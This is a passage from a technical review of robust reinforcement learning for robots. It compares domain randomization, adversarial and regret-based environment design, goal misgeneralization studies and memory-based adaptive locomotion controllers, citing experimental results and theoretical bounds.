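A single adversary made almost no difference on the training ranges. Three adversaries did better than one in every comparison, though the improvement was tiny for the ant, a four-legged robot. On the hopper's new tests, the benefit peaked at about three adversaries, possibly because each additional adversary leaves less data for the others.

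Randomization had the highest score in all four rows for the hopper and the ant, but on the half-cheetah it did worse than every other method, even on its own training range. Its average there was 32 percent below that of a policy trained with no variation. Vinitsky and colleagues found that the randomized policy did much better at low friction and much worse elsewhere. They suggest that training for an average let it specialize in part of the range, and that optimization difficulties also contributed.

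The optimization problem must explain most of the failure. Maximizing the average return can lower the return in some worlds, but the policy with the best average over the range cannot average less than a policy that never trained on it. The learning algorithm had therefore failed to maximize its objective. When the team changed the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5 times the normal value, randomization became the most robust method. This is good evidence that a poorly chosen range can make randomized training fail, but not evidence against maximizing the average.

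### Penalizing disagreement between simulators

Pessimism does not require a second learner. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", separate safety from performance. The policy maximizes average return, but a second quantity, the cost, must stay below a budget d. The cost might count collisions, for example. Ordinary randomization would require only that the average simulated cost stay below d, and the real cost can be higher. As and colleagues bound the difference:

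real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) · D

D is the distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, averaged over the situations the policy encounters in simulation. L measures how sharply future cost can change between nearby states. With γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so even small errors per step can matter.

Nobody can calculate D without data from the real robot, so SPiDR estimates it from disagreement between simulators. At each step, it passes the current state and action to n randomized simulators and adds up the variances of their predictions for each component of the next state. The sum, v(s,a), enters the training cost:

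c(s,a) + λ · v(s,a)

If simulated cars with different grip end up close together after a slow turn but far apart after a fast one, the fast turn uses more of the safety budget. The policy therefore slows down where the simulators are least reliable. In the tests, eight simulators were enough to keep the policy within this budget, and increasing the number to 32 added little training time.

As and colleagues prove that the policy will meet the real safety limit if λ·v is at least as large as the penalty that the true mismatch would require. Engineers cannot confirm this condition from simulation alone, because simulators that share an error can agree and all be wrong. However, in one simulated test where the target car had effects that the training simulator lacked, SPiDR was the only method that stayed within the budget.

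On hardware, As and colleagues ran five trials with a small race car and ten with a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. SPiDR met the safety limit on both. Policies trained with plain randomization met the limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it on the real robots. SPiDR's caution did not reduce performance much on the Go1, and it improved performance on the race car, where the randomized policy often drove past its target. RAMU, a competing robust method, followed commands in only about 12 percent of trials on the Go1 and fell in the rest, although it ran with its default settings. The trials were few, but few studies of pessimistic training compare it directly with randomization on real robots.

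### Random perturbation as a cheaper alternative

Supporters of averaging reply that random perturbation gets most of the benefit of adversarial training without a second network or alternating training. The evidence supports them on average performance, and often also in comparisons with the original form of RARL. It supports them less on worst-case outcomes when the adversarial method is well designed.

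In the EPOpt experiment, averaging over many worlds nearly doubled the mean return compared with training in one world, and no smaller ε raised it further. But averaging improved the 10th percentile of return only about 40 percent as much as ε = 0.1 did, and the 5th percentile about two thirds as much.

In *RRLS*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) compared several methods on five simulated robots, each with three uncertain parameters. They scaled the results so that ordinary training, with no variation, scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1. In the worst case, randomization averaged 0.52 and RARL 0.33. On average performance, randomization scored 1.68, while RARL scored −0.30, worse than ordinary training. M2TD3 did better than randomization in the worst case but worse on average, as their objectives would predict. RARL had better worst-case scores than randomization on two of the five robots.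 The results varied so much between training runs that many of the differences on individual robots are uncertain.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (2022) also found that randomization performed better than training with an adversarial uncertainty set for walking on A1, a four-legged robot, although it learned more slowly. For two-legged walking, *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) found that adversarial training increased the average time before a fall by about 15 percent when a constant force pushed on the torso.

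Lee and Lee tested the reply most directly, because they included a policy trained with random pushes. They used two simulated tasks, balancing a single and a double pendulum on a cart, and trained every method 20 times. On the single pendulum, randomizing the masses gave the lowest cost under the least favorable masses, 11.8 compared with 16.7 for CoDRA and 21.9 for RARL. But it also made the policies more vulnerable to pushes. Under the strongest push, their cost was 53.6, the highest of any method, compared with 28.8 for training with no variation.

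On the double pendulum, which is harder to balance, CoDRA had the lowest cost at every level of force. With a push of 4 units, its policies fell in 8 percent of episodes, compared with at least 54 percent for the five other methods in the main comparison. With no push in the test, training with random pushes achieved about two thirds of CoDRA's reduction in cost. The cost was roughly 2.4 after training without variation, 0.91 after random pushes and 0.08 after CoDRA. With a push of 2 units, the cost was 2.54 for random pushes and 0.62 for CoDRA. When only the masses changed, the average cost was 1.28 for random pushes and 0.89 for CoDRA, a difference that chance could explain.

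CoDRA's policies did far better even in the unchanged simulator, which suggests that the other methods had not fully learned the task. Some of CoDRA's advantage may therefore not come from robustness. The random pushes were also poor training for this test. Lee and Lee drew a new force at every step, so the pushes largely canceled out, but they then tested the policies with a constant push. Drawing one force per episode and holding it constant, as domain randomization usually does with mass, would match the test more closely.

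## Training for the smallest regret

An adversary that minimizes a policy's return can make the task impossible even without applying strong forces. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happened when they trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in random mazes. Their adversary collected the mazes where the mouse's return was lowest. Walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 18 percent of the random mazes, but in about 80 percent of the adversary's collection for most training settings. The resulting policies did badly even in ordinary mazes, probably because the mouse so rarely got a reward in training.

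In regret-based training, the adversary looks for the world with the highest regret, not the lowest return:

min over π of ( max over ξ of [ V\*(ξ) − V^π(ξ) ] )

If no path leads to the cheese, the best policy and the current one both score 0, so the regret is 0 and the adversary gains nothing by choosing that maze. If a path exists and the mouse fails to find it, the regret is the full reward the best policy would have collected.

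Dennis and colleagues proved that minimizing the largest regret favors reliable success when success and failure are clearly distinct. Suppose a score of 75 or more counts as success, and policy A scores 75 in each of five worlds. Five other policies each score 100 in four worlds and 0 in the fifth, and each fails in a different world. These five average 80, so training for the average selects one of them. But each has a regret of 100 in the world where it fails, while A's regret is never more than 25. In general, if the gap between the worst success and the best failure is wider than the spread of scores within either group, a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible has a smaller maximum regret than any policy that fails in a solvable world.

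The proof gives each policy a single score in each world, which can hide occasional failures. A policy that picked one of the other five at random before each episode would average 80 in every world. Its expected regret would be 20, which is lower than A's, even though it would fail one time in five.

### PAIRED

Nobody knows V\*(ξ) for a newly generated maze, so Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second learner. Their method, PAIRED, trains three networks: a generator that builds worlds, a protagonist (the policy that engineers want to use), and an antagonist. One round has four steps:

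1. The generator builds a maze by placing the agent, the goal and up to 50 blocks.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times.
3. The antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return serves as the estimate of regret.
4. The generator and the antagonist learn to increase this estimate, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

An impossible maze gives the generator no reward, because both agents fail. The generator does best with an easy maze that the protagonist cannot yet solve, because the antagonist receives more reward for reaching the goal sooner. An agent that reaches the goal in M of the T allowed steps receives 1 − 0.9·M/T. If the protagonist fails, the estimated regret is 0.91 when the antagonist needs a tenth of the allowed steps, but only 0.28 when it needs four fifths. Once the protagonist can solve the easy mazes, the generator has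 to build harder ones.

Dennis and colleagues call the general problem unsupervised environment design. Engineers specify what can vary, and an algorithm chooses the training worlds to suit the policy's current abilities. Domain randomization is the special case in which the choice of worlds doesn't depend on those abilities.

In PAIRED, the protagonist provably minimizes maximum regret if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy, and if the generator and antagonist jointly respond as well as possible. Training is not guaranteed to reach that equilibrium. But PAIRED did avoid impossible tasks in a test on the simulated hopper, where the adversary's torques grew until they were as strong as the robot's own. Once they were that strong, an adversary that minimized the return kept it at zero for the rest of training, while PAIRED kept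 the task solvable.

Dennis and colleagues also tested the policies on hand-designed mazes that had not appeared in training. PAIRED's agents solved one called Labyrinth in 40 percent of trials and one called Maze in 18 percent. Agents trained by plain randomization solved neither, and those trained against a return-minimizing adversary solved Labyrinth in 10 percent of trials and never solved Maze.

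This comparison put randomization at a disadvantage. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the randomized mazes had at most 25 blocks, while PAIRED could use up to 50. Raising randomization's limit to 50 was enough for it to outperform PAIRED.

### Replaying and editing difficult worlds

PAIRED's generator also learns slowly, since it receives its reward only after building a whole maze. Jiang and colleagues replaced it with random search. Their method builds on *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020), which keeps a collection of past training worlds ("levels") and returns more often to those from which the policy seems likely to learn most. It also favors worlds it has not revisited for a long time, because their scores may be out of date. The newer version, robust PLR, alternates at random between two operations:

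- It generates a random world, runs the policy there without training on the result, and estimates the regret. If the estimate is high enough, the world enters the collection.
- It draws a world from the collection, trains the policy on it, and updates the estimate.

Training on the random runs would pull the policy toward a high average return, so discarding them is less wasteful than it seems. Jiang and colleagues prove that if a share p of training uses the selected worlds, the policy's maximum regret at equilibrium exceeds the smallest possible by at most 2(1 − p) times the range of possible returns. With p = 0.5 and returns between 0 and 1, that limit is 1, which guarantees nothing. With p = 1, the excess is zero.

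Random search works poorly when useful worlds are rare. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds small random edits in a method called ACCEL, which starts with empty rooms. After training on a world from the collection, ACCEL adds or removes a few blocks or moves the goal, then keeps the new version if its estimated regret is high. This works if similar worlds have similar regret, so that one difficult maze leads to many others. Over dozens of generations, the empty rooms turn into complicated mazes.

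Both teams tested their policies on unfamiliar mazes:

| Training method | Jiang and colleagues, mean return on 8 mazes | Parker-Holder and colleagues, share solved on 12 mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Return-minimizing adversary | 0.0 | 0.05 |
| PAIRED | 0.2 | 0.39 |
| Plain randomization | 0.4 | 0.62 |
| Robust PLR | 0.6 | 0.71 |
| ACCEL | – | 0.90 |

Robust PLR's return rose to 0.7 when Jiang and colleagues ran it twice as long, which gave it as many training updates as the methods that train on every run. ACCEL still solved 88 percent when it started from the same random mazes as the other methods, so most of its advantage came from editing rather than the empty rooms. In the second column, Parker-Holder and colleagues took the first two methods' results from the earlier study, where mazes had at most 25 blocks. Their own randomized mazes had up to 60, so those two results are not directly comparable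 with the rest.

On much larger mazes, 51 squares on a side, ACCEL's agents succeeded in 53 percent of trials and robust PLR's agents in 25 percent, while the other methods failed. The agents had learned to follow a wall, a strategy that works in any maze of that type. On rough terrain, a simulated two-legged walker trained with ACCEL reached almost 75 percent of the best possible score, nearly three times the score with robust PLR.

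Regret-based selection does not always beat randomization. In a car-racing game, Jiang and colleagues tested policies on copies of 20 Formula One tracks. Robust PLR did best, but PAIRED did worse than randomization because its generator ended up producing simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. Adding replay improved PAIRED, but it still did worse than randomization. All these tests were simulated, so they measure how well policies handle unfamiliar layouts, not whether those policies transfer to real machines.

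### Poor estimates of regret

Robust PLR and ACCEL have no antagonist, so they estimate regret from the policy's own record. Jiang and colleagues describe two estimates. Positive value loss averages the amounts by which the policy's results exceeded its own predictions. It depends heavily on the current policy, which may be far from the best one. The other, MaxMC, replaces the unknown optimum with the highest return so far in that world:

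estimated regret = average over steps of ( R_max − V(s_t) )

where V(s_t) is the network's prediction of its return from state s_t. If the agent has never solved a maze, R_max is 0. The estimate is then about 0 as well, even if the maze has a solution and the true regret is close to 1.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found in *No Regrets* that, in practice, these regret estimates correlated more closely with how often the policy succeeded than with regret itself. As a result, much of the training took place in worlds the policy had already mastered.

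The team instead chose worlds by "learnability". A world's score is q(1 − q), where q is the fraction of attempts in which the policy succeeds. The score is 0.25 for a world the policy solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves nine times in ten, and 0 for one it always or never solves. The method first runs the policy in a large batch of random worlds to score them, then trains it on a mixture of high-scoring and random worlds. It did better than earlier regret-based methods in several tasks that end in either success or failure, including mazes.

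Learnability is easier to measure than regret, but choosing worlds by learnability loses the minimax guarantee. For a solvable world that gives a reward of 1 for success, the true regret is 1 − q, so a world where the policy always fails has the highest possible regret but a learnability of 0. Choosing by learnability favors worlds where the policy can make progress now, and can leave out those where it is weakest.

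Researchers were still pursuing both approaches in 2026. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects training worlds by learnability, while *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) keeps regret as the objective and tries to estimate it better. *DiscoGen* (2026) generates tasks in algorithm discovery. Its subjects include unsupervised environment design, where the starting code is Rutherford and colleagues' method.

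### Why training can stall

Training can stall even when regret is computed exactly. Suppose an agent faces two identical doors and receives 1 point if it opens the one that hides the goal. The best policy for either world scores 1, but an agent that cannot tell the worlds apart can do no better than toss a coin, so its maximum regret is at least 0.5. Suppose it also has a regret of 0.4 in a certain maze, which practice could reduce to zero. The adversary will keep choosing the doors, because 0.5 is more than 0.4, and the agent will never practice in the maze. Improving there would not lower its maximum regret, which is already as low as possible. Hidden friction can cause the same problem when no single gait suits every floor.

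In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) address this by solving a series of games. Once the first game settles, they fix the policy's behavior in the worlds the adversary chose and let a new adversary choose among the rest. The agent in the example would keep tossing a coin at the doors and start practicing in the maze. The process repeats until the adversaries have covered every world. Beukman and colleagues prove that each round preserves the lowest possible maximum regret and never raises the worst regret among the remaining worlds. In their experiments, ordinary regret-based training stopped improving early, while an algorithm based on this idea kept learning.

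### Learning the wrong goal

A policy can also fail in a new world by skillfully pursuing the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs past obstacles and receives a reward for collecting a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skillfully to the end.

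A success rate can hide this failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent picked up the relocated coin in 59 percent of levels, but a baseline agent did so in 55.5 percent, since the coin is often in the agent's path. The trained agent did not turn back for coins it had missed.

Varying the coin's position in training helps. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, placed it at random within the last fifth of the level, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent learned the wrong goal less often as they randomized the coin's position in more levels, and that doing so in 2 percent of levels was enough to prevent the problem. But engineers can vary the coin's position only if they suspect that it matters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked whether regret-based selection could find the important worlds without engineers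 having to identify them.

The theory compares two objectives, assuming that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that a fraction α of training worlds distinguishes the true goal from the wrong one. It allows an error of ε because real training finds only approximately optimal policies.

- If α is at most ε, some policy within ε of the best average return pursues the wrong goal.
- If a policy's maximum regret is within ε of the smallest possible, its average return is within ε of the best under every distribution over the same worlds.

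Suppose the cheese is in the top-left corner of 99 percent of mazes. A mouse that always runs to that corner loses at most 0.01 on average, and an imperfect learning algorithm may never correct so small a loss. But the mouse's regret is close to 1 in a maze where the cheese is near it and not in that corner, so an adversary that maximizes regret will choose such mazes until the mouse learns to follow the cheese. The second result is simple to prove. A policy that observes the whole maze can in principle have zero regret in every maze, so the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy with at most ε regret in every world also has at most ε regret on average, however often each world occurs.

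### Testing whether regret finds the rare worlds

The first result shows only that a bad policy can score well, not that training will find it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore trained simulated mice on three tasks. In the first two, the true goal was to reach the cheese. Most training mazes put the cheese in the corner in the first task and on a dish in the second, so a mouse could learn to go to the corner or the dish instead. In the third, the true goal was to open chests, but keys were scarcer than chests in most training mazes, so a mouse could learn to collect keys for their own sake. The share of training mazes that distinguished the true goal from the alternative ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, while almost all the test mazes did so.

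The team compared domain randomization with robust PLR and ACCEL. Each regret-based method either used an estimate similar to MaxMC or calculated the best return exactly, which is possible in small mazes.

With randomization, the mice learned the wrong goal in the corner and key tasks unless about 10 percent of training mazes separated the goals. In the dish task, 1 percent was enough. Every regret-based method succeeded in the corner task when 1 percent of mazes separated the goals, and ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three tasks even when only 1 in 100,000 did. The regret-based runs took about twice as long because scoring mazes requires extra attempts. The extra time does not explain the result, since 1.5 billion steps of randomized training in the dish task did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

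The dish task was designed partly to produce the failure. The mouse's input repeated the dish's position six times and gave the cheese's position once, which made the dish easier to learn. When each position appeared once, even randomized training was fairly robust. The extra copies made randomized training much worse but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

Regret-based training also failed in some cases. Each method except ACCEL with exact regret failed when the separating mazes were too rare for it to find and repeat. When no training maze separated the goals, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create one that did, for example by moving the cheese. In the key task, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than plain randomization. The separating mazes had only three chests, so the mouse rarely achieved a high return there by chance. The estimated regret was therefore too low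 in those mazes, and ACCEL filled its collection with others.

The approach also needs a reward function that is correct in the rare worlds, and a generator that can produce them. *COvolve* (2026) uses language models to write both the environments and the policies, which compete in a two-player game. This could produce worlds that random edits would rarely reach, but it does not fix a wrong reward.

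The guarantee is weaker when part of the world is hidden from the policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the possible shortfall then grows by the unavoidable regret in the least favorable mix of worlds minus the unavoidable regret in the worlds where the policy will be used. In the two-door example, the first amount is 0.5. The second is zero for an agent that will only work in solvable, fully visible mazes, so the agent could fall short by 0.5 there and still meet the minimax-regret objective.

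## The case for policies that identify the world while acting

An agent looking for a goal behind one of two identical doors can do no better than chance on its first try. If the goal stays behind the same door, an agent that remembers the result can open the right one every time afterward. Over 100 tries, an agent with memory opens the wrong door 0.5 times on average, compared with 50 times for an agent without memory.

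The main argument for memory policies, whose actions depend on their past observations and actions, is that they can identify which world they are in and then do almost as well as a specialist. They lose some reward at the start, while they are identifying the world, as in the earlier example of the three floors.

Engineers can combine memory with any of the earlier training objectives. In *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a lecture for a Stanford course, Shi says that plain randomization resembles robust control, where one fixed controller must tolerate every condition, while learning to adapt resembles adaptive control, where the controller changes with the conditions. Shi notes that the two approaches do not conflict.

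### A worked example with two worlds

Grand-Clément analyzes a similar example in which the rewards never stop. From the starting state, an agent chooses between two actions. One leads to a good state and the other to a bad state, and which is which depends on the world. The agent receives a reward of 1 for leaving the good state and 0 for leaving the bad state, and returns to the start either way. It therefore makes a choice every second step and receives any reward one step later. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the possible rewards are worth 0.9, 0.9³, 0.9⁵ and so on.

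- An agent that receives the world's identity in advance reaches the good state every time. Its return is γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1 − γ²) = 0.9/0.19, or about 4.74.
- An agent without memory can only fix a probability x of taking the first action. It reaches the good state with probability x in one world and 1 − x in the other, so its guaranteed return is 4.74 times the smaller of the two. The best choice is x = ½, which guarantees about 2.37.
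- An agent with memory tosses a coin once. If it reaches the good state, it repeats that action forever, and otherwise it switches to the other action forever. It gets the first reward half the time and every later reward for certain. In either world its return is γ/2 + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = 0.45 + 3.84, or about 4.29.

The agent with memory scores 0.45 points lower than it would if it knew which world it was in, and the agent without memory scores 2.37 points lower. If γ rises to 0.99, so that the distant future matters more, the gap is still only about 0.5 points with memory but grows to about 25 without it.

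Memory helps this much because the two worlds are so different. Suppose instead that the first action leads to the good state with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, where p can be anything from 0 to 1. If p = ½, both actions succeed half the time, so there is no better action to discover, and no policy can guarantee more than 2.37. The first result would also no longer hold if an adversary could swap the worlds at every visit, as rectangular models allow.

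Learning takes longer between these extremes. If p is either 0.6 or 0.4, the agent needs roughly 65 tries to identify the better action with 95 percent confidence, but each wrong choice lowers its chance of a reward by only 0.2.

### Randomization as a hidden choice of world

Chen and colleagues studied how much a memory policy can lose in general. They model domain randomization as a latent MDP. At the start of each episode, a random draw selects one of M equally likely worlds, which stays fixed for all H steps. The policy observes the states it passes through but never which world it is in.

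They assume that the real world is one of the M, and that training finds π_DR, the memory policy with the highest average return. Finding it exactly is intractable in general, as noted earlier. They also assume that in every world, some policy can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average, where D is called the diameter, so no mistake is permanent.

If each step pays between 0 and 1, the sim-to-real gap can be as large as H. Up to constant factors, the main results are:

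- If the worlds are clearly separated, the gap of π_DR is at most D · M³ · log(MH) · log²(|S|MH/δ) / δ⁴.
- Without that condition, the gap is at most D · √( M³ · H · log(MH) ).
- For some sets of M worlds, every policy has a gap of at least √(DMH) in one of them.

Here |S| is the number of states and δ measures the separation between worlds. For any two worlds, there must be at least one state and action where the absolute differences between their next-state probabilities add up to δ or more. In the two-world example, δ is 2, the largest possible value. In the version where p is 0.6 or 0.4, δ is 0.4.

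The first bound grows only with the cube of log H, because a policy loses almost nothing more once it has identified its world. The second grows roughly with √H, so an episode 100 times longer allows a total loss a little more than 10 times as large, and the loss per step shrinks toward zero. For a policy without memory, the loss can grow in proportion to H, as in the two-world example.

The third result is consistent with the first because its worlds become harder to tell apart as H grows. In a simple version, there are M slot machines. One pays out with probability 1/2 + ε and the others with probability 1/2, and the world determines which machine is better. Finding it takes on the order of M/ε² tries. If ε is about √(M/H), the search takes about H tries, which is the whole episode, and losing ε at each step adds up to about √(MH). If the separation between worlds stays fixed as H grows,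 a long enough episode leaves plenty of time to use what the policy has learned.

The second bound has the same dependence on H as the third, apart from a logarithm, but it is larger by a factor of M√D. It is also very loose for ordinary tasks. With ten worlds and a diameter of 10, and leaving out the constant, it drops below the trivial limit of H only for episodes of more than about 1.7 million steps, which is over nine hours at 50 decisions a second. The theory explains why memory should help in the long run, but it can't be used to predict how a robot will do in a 20-second trial.

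### From one good policy to the average-optimal one

Chen and colleagues know only that π_DR has the highest average return, so their proof compares it with a policy that is easier to analyze. The comparison relies on the lemma that if some policy loses at most C in each of the M worlds, compared with the best policy for that world, then π_DR loses at most MC in any of them.

To prove this, call the first policy π̂. Its average loss is at most C. π_DR maximizes the average return, which also minimizes the average loss, so its average loss is at most C too. Its losses in the M worlds therefore add up to at most MC. No loss is negative, so each one, including the loss in the real world, is at most MC.

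The lemma also applies to the table of four walking policies. Policy D loses at most 3 points on each of the three floors, so B, which has the best average, can lose at most 9 on any floor. B's actual largest loss is 4.

What remains is to find a suitable π̂. For separated worlds, it works by elimination:

1. Pick two candidate worlds and find the state and action where their predictions differ most.
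2. Go to that state, try the action many times, and discard the world that makes the results less likely.
3. Repeat until one candidate is left, then follow the specialist policy for that world.

The best route to the chosen state depends on the world, so the policy tries the best route for each of the M worlds in turn, for 2D steps each. The route for the true world succeeds at least half the time, so each visit takes on the order of MD steps. With up to M − 1 eliminations, the testing takes on the order of DM² steps, times the number of tries per test. Each step loses at most 1 point, so this total number of steps is also the limit C on the loss, and the lemma multiplies C by M.

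If the worlds may be nearly identical, elimination could take arbitrarily long. In that case, π̂ acts as if it were in the most rewarding world that the evidence still allows. The policy loses little as long as events match what would be expected in that world. A mismatch is evidence against that world, and the policy moves on to the next most rewarding one. This version loses at most about D√(MH log(MH)), and multiplying by M gives the second bound.

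### Infinitely many worlds and permanent mistakes

Friction can take infinitely many values, which makes a bound of MC useless. Chen and colleagues therefore replace M with 1/ν, where ν is the probability that a random draw lands within a distance ε of the real world:

Gap(π_DR) ≤ C/ν + Lε

L measures how quickly the return of π_DR changes between neighboring worlds. C now depends on how varied the worlds are instead of how many there are.

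Suppose a world counts as near if each parameter falls within a certain tenth of its range. With one randomized parameter, ν is 0.1. With three independent ones, it is 0.001, so the bound contains 1,000 times C. Randomizing more parameters or widening their ranges weakens the guarantee, even if the real world is still within the training range.

The division by ν reflects a weakness of training for the average, as an example adapted from the same paper shows. An agent presses one of two buttons 100 times. The first always gives ½ point. The second gives at least ¼ point less than the first in 404 possible worlds and ½ point more in one. Pressing the second button once would reveal whether the agent is in the rare world. But that test loses at least ¼ point in each of the 404 worlds, or at least 101 points in total, and gains at most 50 points in the rare one. The policy with the best average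 therefore never tests the second button, and it loses 50 points if the rare world is the real one. A policy that always tested it would lose less than half a point in any world, so training to minimize the maximum regret would favor testing.

The guarantee fails when mistakes are permanent, even if there are few worlds. Suppose one of M actions leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, all the others lead to a state that gives no reward forever, and the good action is different in each world. The first choice determines which state the agent stays in, so the agent can only guess, and it loses almost the entire reward with probability 1 − 1/M. Making the good and bad states permanent in Grand-Clément's example would have a similar effect. An agent that knew the world in advance would collect 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 9, but no other agent could guarantee more than 4.5,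 even with memory, because it would identify the world only after making the irreversible choice.

### A teacher with full information and a student with a history

In practice, training a memory policy is harder than training an ordinary one. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) report that their network did not learn to walk on rough ground in a reasonable time by reinforcement learning alone. They divided the problem into two stages, both in simulation:

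1. They trained a teacher policy by reinforcement learning. Besides the robot's own measurements, it received facts available only in a simulator, such as the shape of the ground around each foot, the friction, and the contact forces.
2. They trained a student policy to imitate the teacher. The student received only a recent history of measurements from the robot's joints and motion sensors, which the real robot also has.

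The student's training minimizes

‖ a_teacher − a_student ‖² + ‖ l_teacher − l_student ‖²

where a is the action and l is a short list of numbers in which the teacher's network summarizes the ground and the contacts. The second term trains the student to reconstruct that summary from its history. During this stage the student controls the simulated robot, and the teacher supplies the action it would have taken in each situation. The training data then include the situations that result from the student's own mistakes, which reduces the compounding errors described at the start.

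Lee and colleagues simulated only rigid ground, and chose terrain that the current policy could cross 50 to 90 percent of the time. The student policy still controlled two generations of the ANYmal robot in mud, snow, running water and thick vegetation. On moss it averaged 0.45 meters per second, compared with 0.20 for an earlier hand-designed controller. It completed four 60-minute missions without a failure in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots that explore underground spaces.

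The robot had no camera, but it changed its gait after touching an obstacle. On flat ground, its front feet rose at most 13.6 centimeters. After one front foot hit a step 16.8 centimeters high, the robot raised that foot by up to 22.5 centimeters and got over. The training did not specify this reaction. The reaction is good evidence that the policy used its recent history, though the comparison with a hand-designed controller can't show how much of the overall improvement came from memory.

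Imitation also can't teach a student to seek information that its teacher is given. A teacher that receives the friction as an input doesn't need to test the floor, so a student that only copies it won't learn to test it either. The student can use only the evidence that ordinary walking produces.

### Rapid motor adaptation

In *RMA* (2021), Kumar, Fu and colleagues separated the estimate of the world from the walking policy. Their method, rapid motor adaptation, also trains in two phases. In the first phase, the simulator supplies 17 numbers that describe the robot's situation, including its load, the strength of its 12 motors, and the friction. An encoder network compresses them into a list of eight numbers, z. The walking policy receives z along with the robot's current state and previous action, and reinforcement learning trains both networks together.

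In the second phase, an adaptation module learns to estimate z from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. Training minimizes ‖ẑ − z‖², where ẑ is the module's estimate. On the robot, the module updates ẑ about ten times a second, and the walking policy uses the latest ẑ to choose an action 100 times a second.

Estimating z is easier than estimating all 17 numbers. Two different combinations of load and motor strength may produce the same motion, and then no history can distinguish them. But if both require the same response, the policy can respond correctly without identifying the actual combination.

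Kumar and colleagues compared several methods in simulation, with three training runs of each and 1,000 test episodes per run:

| Method | Success | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Randomization without memory | 62.4% | 1.13 m |
| Estimating the simulator parameters themselves | 56.5% | 1.17 m |
| Optimizing z with test runs in the new world | 41.7% | 0.95 m |
| Rapid motor adaptation, module switched off | 52.1% | 1.15 m |
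| Rapid motor adaptation | 73.5% | 1.34 m |
| The same design, given the true z | 76.2% | 1.35 m |

With half a second of history, the adaptive policy closed about 80 percent of the gap between the policy with no information and the one given the true values. But with its adaptation module switched off, it succeeded less often than the policy trained with plain randomization. A policy that relies on an estimate can be more fragile than one trained with plain randomization when the estimate is wrong.

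The test conditions favored fast adaptation. The simulator redrew the parameters about once a second on average, so the world changed before the method that needed 40,000 samples could collect them. That method might have done much better in a world that stayed the same for hours.

The hardware tests used a 12-kilogram Unitree A1 robot, with five trials of each indoor test. The robot could carry up to its own weight, although the training loads had stopped at 6 kilograms. With the module switched off and more than 8 kilograms on its back, it rarely fell but failed to move forward. On an oily plastic sheet, the estimate ẑ changed after the first slip and stayed changed while the robot crossed. The robot succeeded in 90 percent of its runs on the sheet and 70 percent of its trials on a flight of outdoor stairs, which it had never encountered in training.

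### Adaptation inside a transformer

A network with memory can both estimate the world and act in it, without a separate module for estimation. OpenAI's robot hand already used one network this way, and its Rubik's Cube successor showed signs of adapting. *Real-World Humanoid Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning* (Radosavovic, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. The transformer receives the last 16 observations and actions, which cover about a third of a second, and outputs the next action. Its weights stay fixed on the robot, so any adaptation comes from the changing input. Researchers call this in-context adaptation because it resembles the way a language model learns a new task from examples in its prompt.

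The training combines a teacher with reinforcement learning:

L = L_RL + λ · D_KL( π_student ‖ π_teacher )

L_RL is the reinforcement learning loss, and the second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes differences from the teacher's action probabilities. The weight λ typically reaches zero halfway through training. From then on, the student learns from reward alone and can act differently from the teacher where its more limited information requires it. In tests on slopes, this combination did better than pure imitation or pure reinforcement learning, which fits the argument that copying an informed teacher is not enough.

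The controller ran on Digit, a 45-kilogram humanoid about 1.6 meters tall. Radosavovic and colleagues observed no falls in a week of full-day outdoor tests. The robot switched to short strides on a downward slope, then returned to its normal gait on level ground. Like ANYmal, it lifted its legs higher after catching a foot on a step, though it had never encountered steps in training.

They also varied the network while keeping the training procedure the same. A longer history improved walking speed on slopes. In 30 simulated trials across three kinds of terrain, the transformer succeeded considerably more often than a network without memory, and more often than two older designs with memory. These comparisons isolate the value of memory better than the outdoor tests do.

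Because teacher-student training, rapid motor adaptation and in-context transformers all infer the dynamics after deployment, He and Xu group them into one family. Newer systems often merge the two training stages. Shi describes a humanoid controller called FALCON, whose policy receives only current measurements and a four-step history. A second network, which predicts future reward during training, also receives information the robot lacks, such as the force on its hands. Engineers discard this network before deployment.

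### One controller for many bodies

*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) randomized the robot itself, training one policy on randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. The training set contained no exact copy of any commercial robot, and the policy received no description of the body it controlled.

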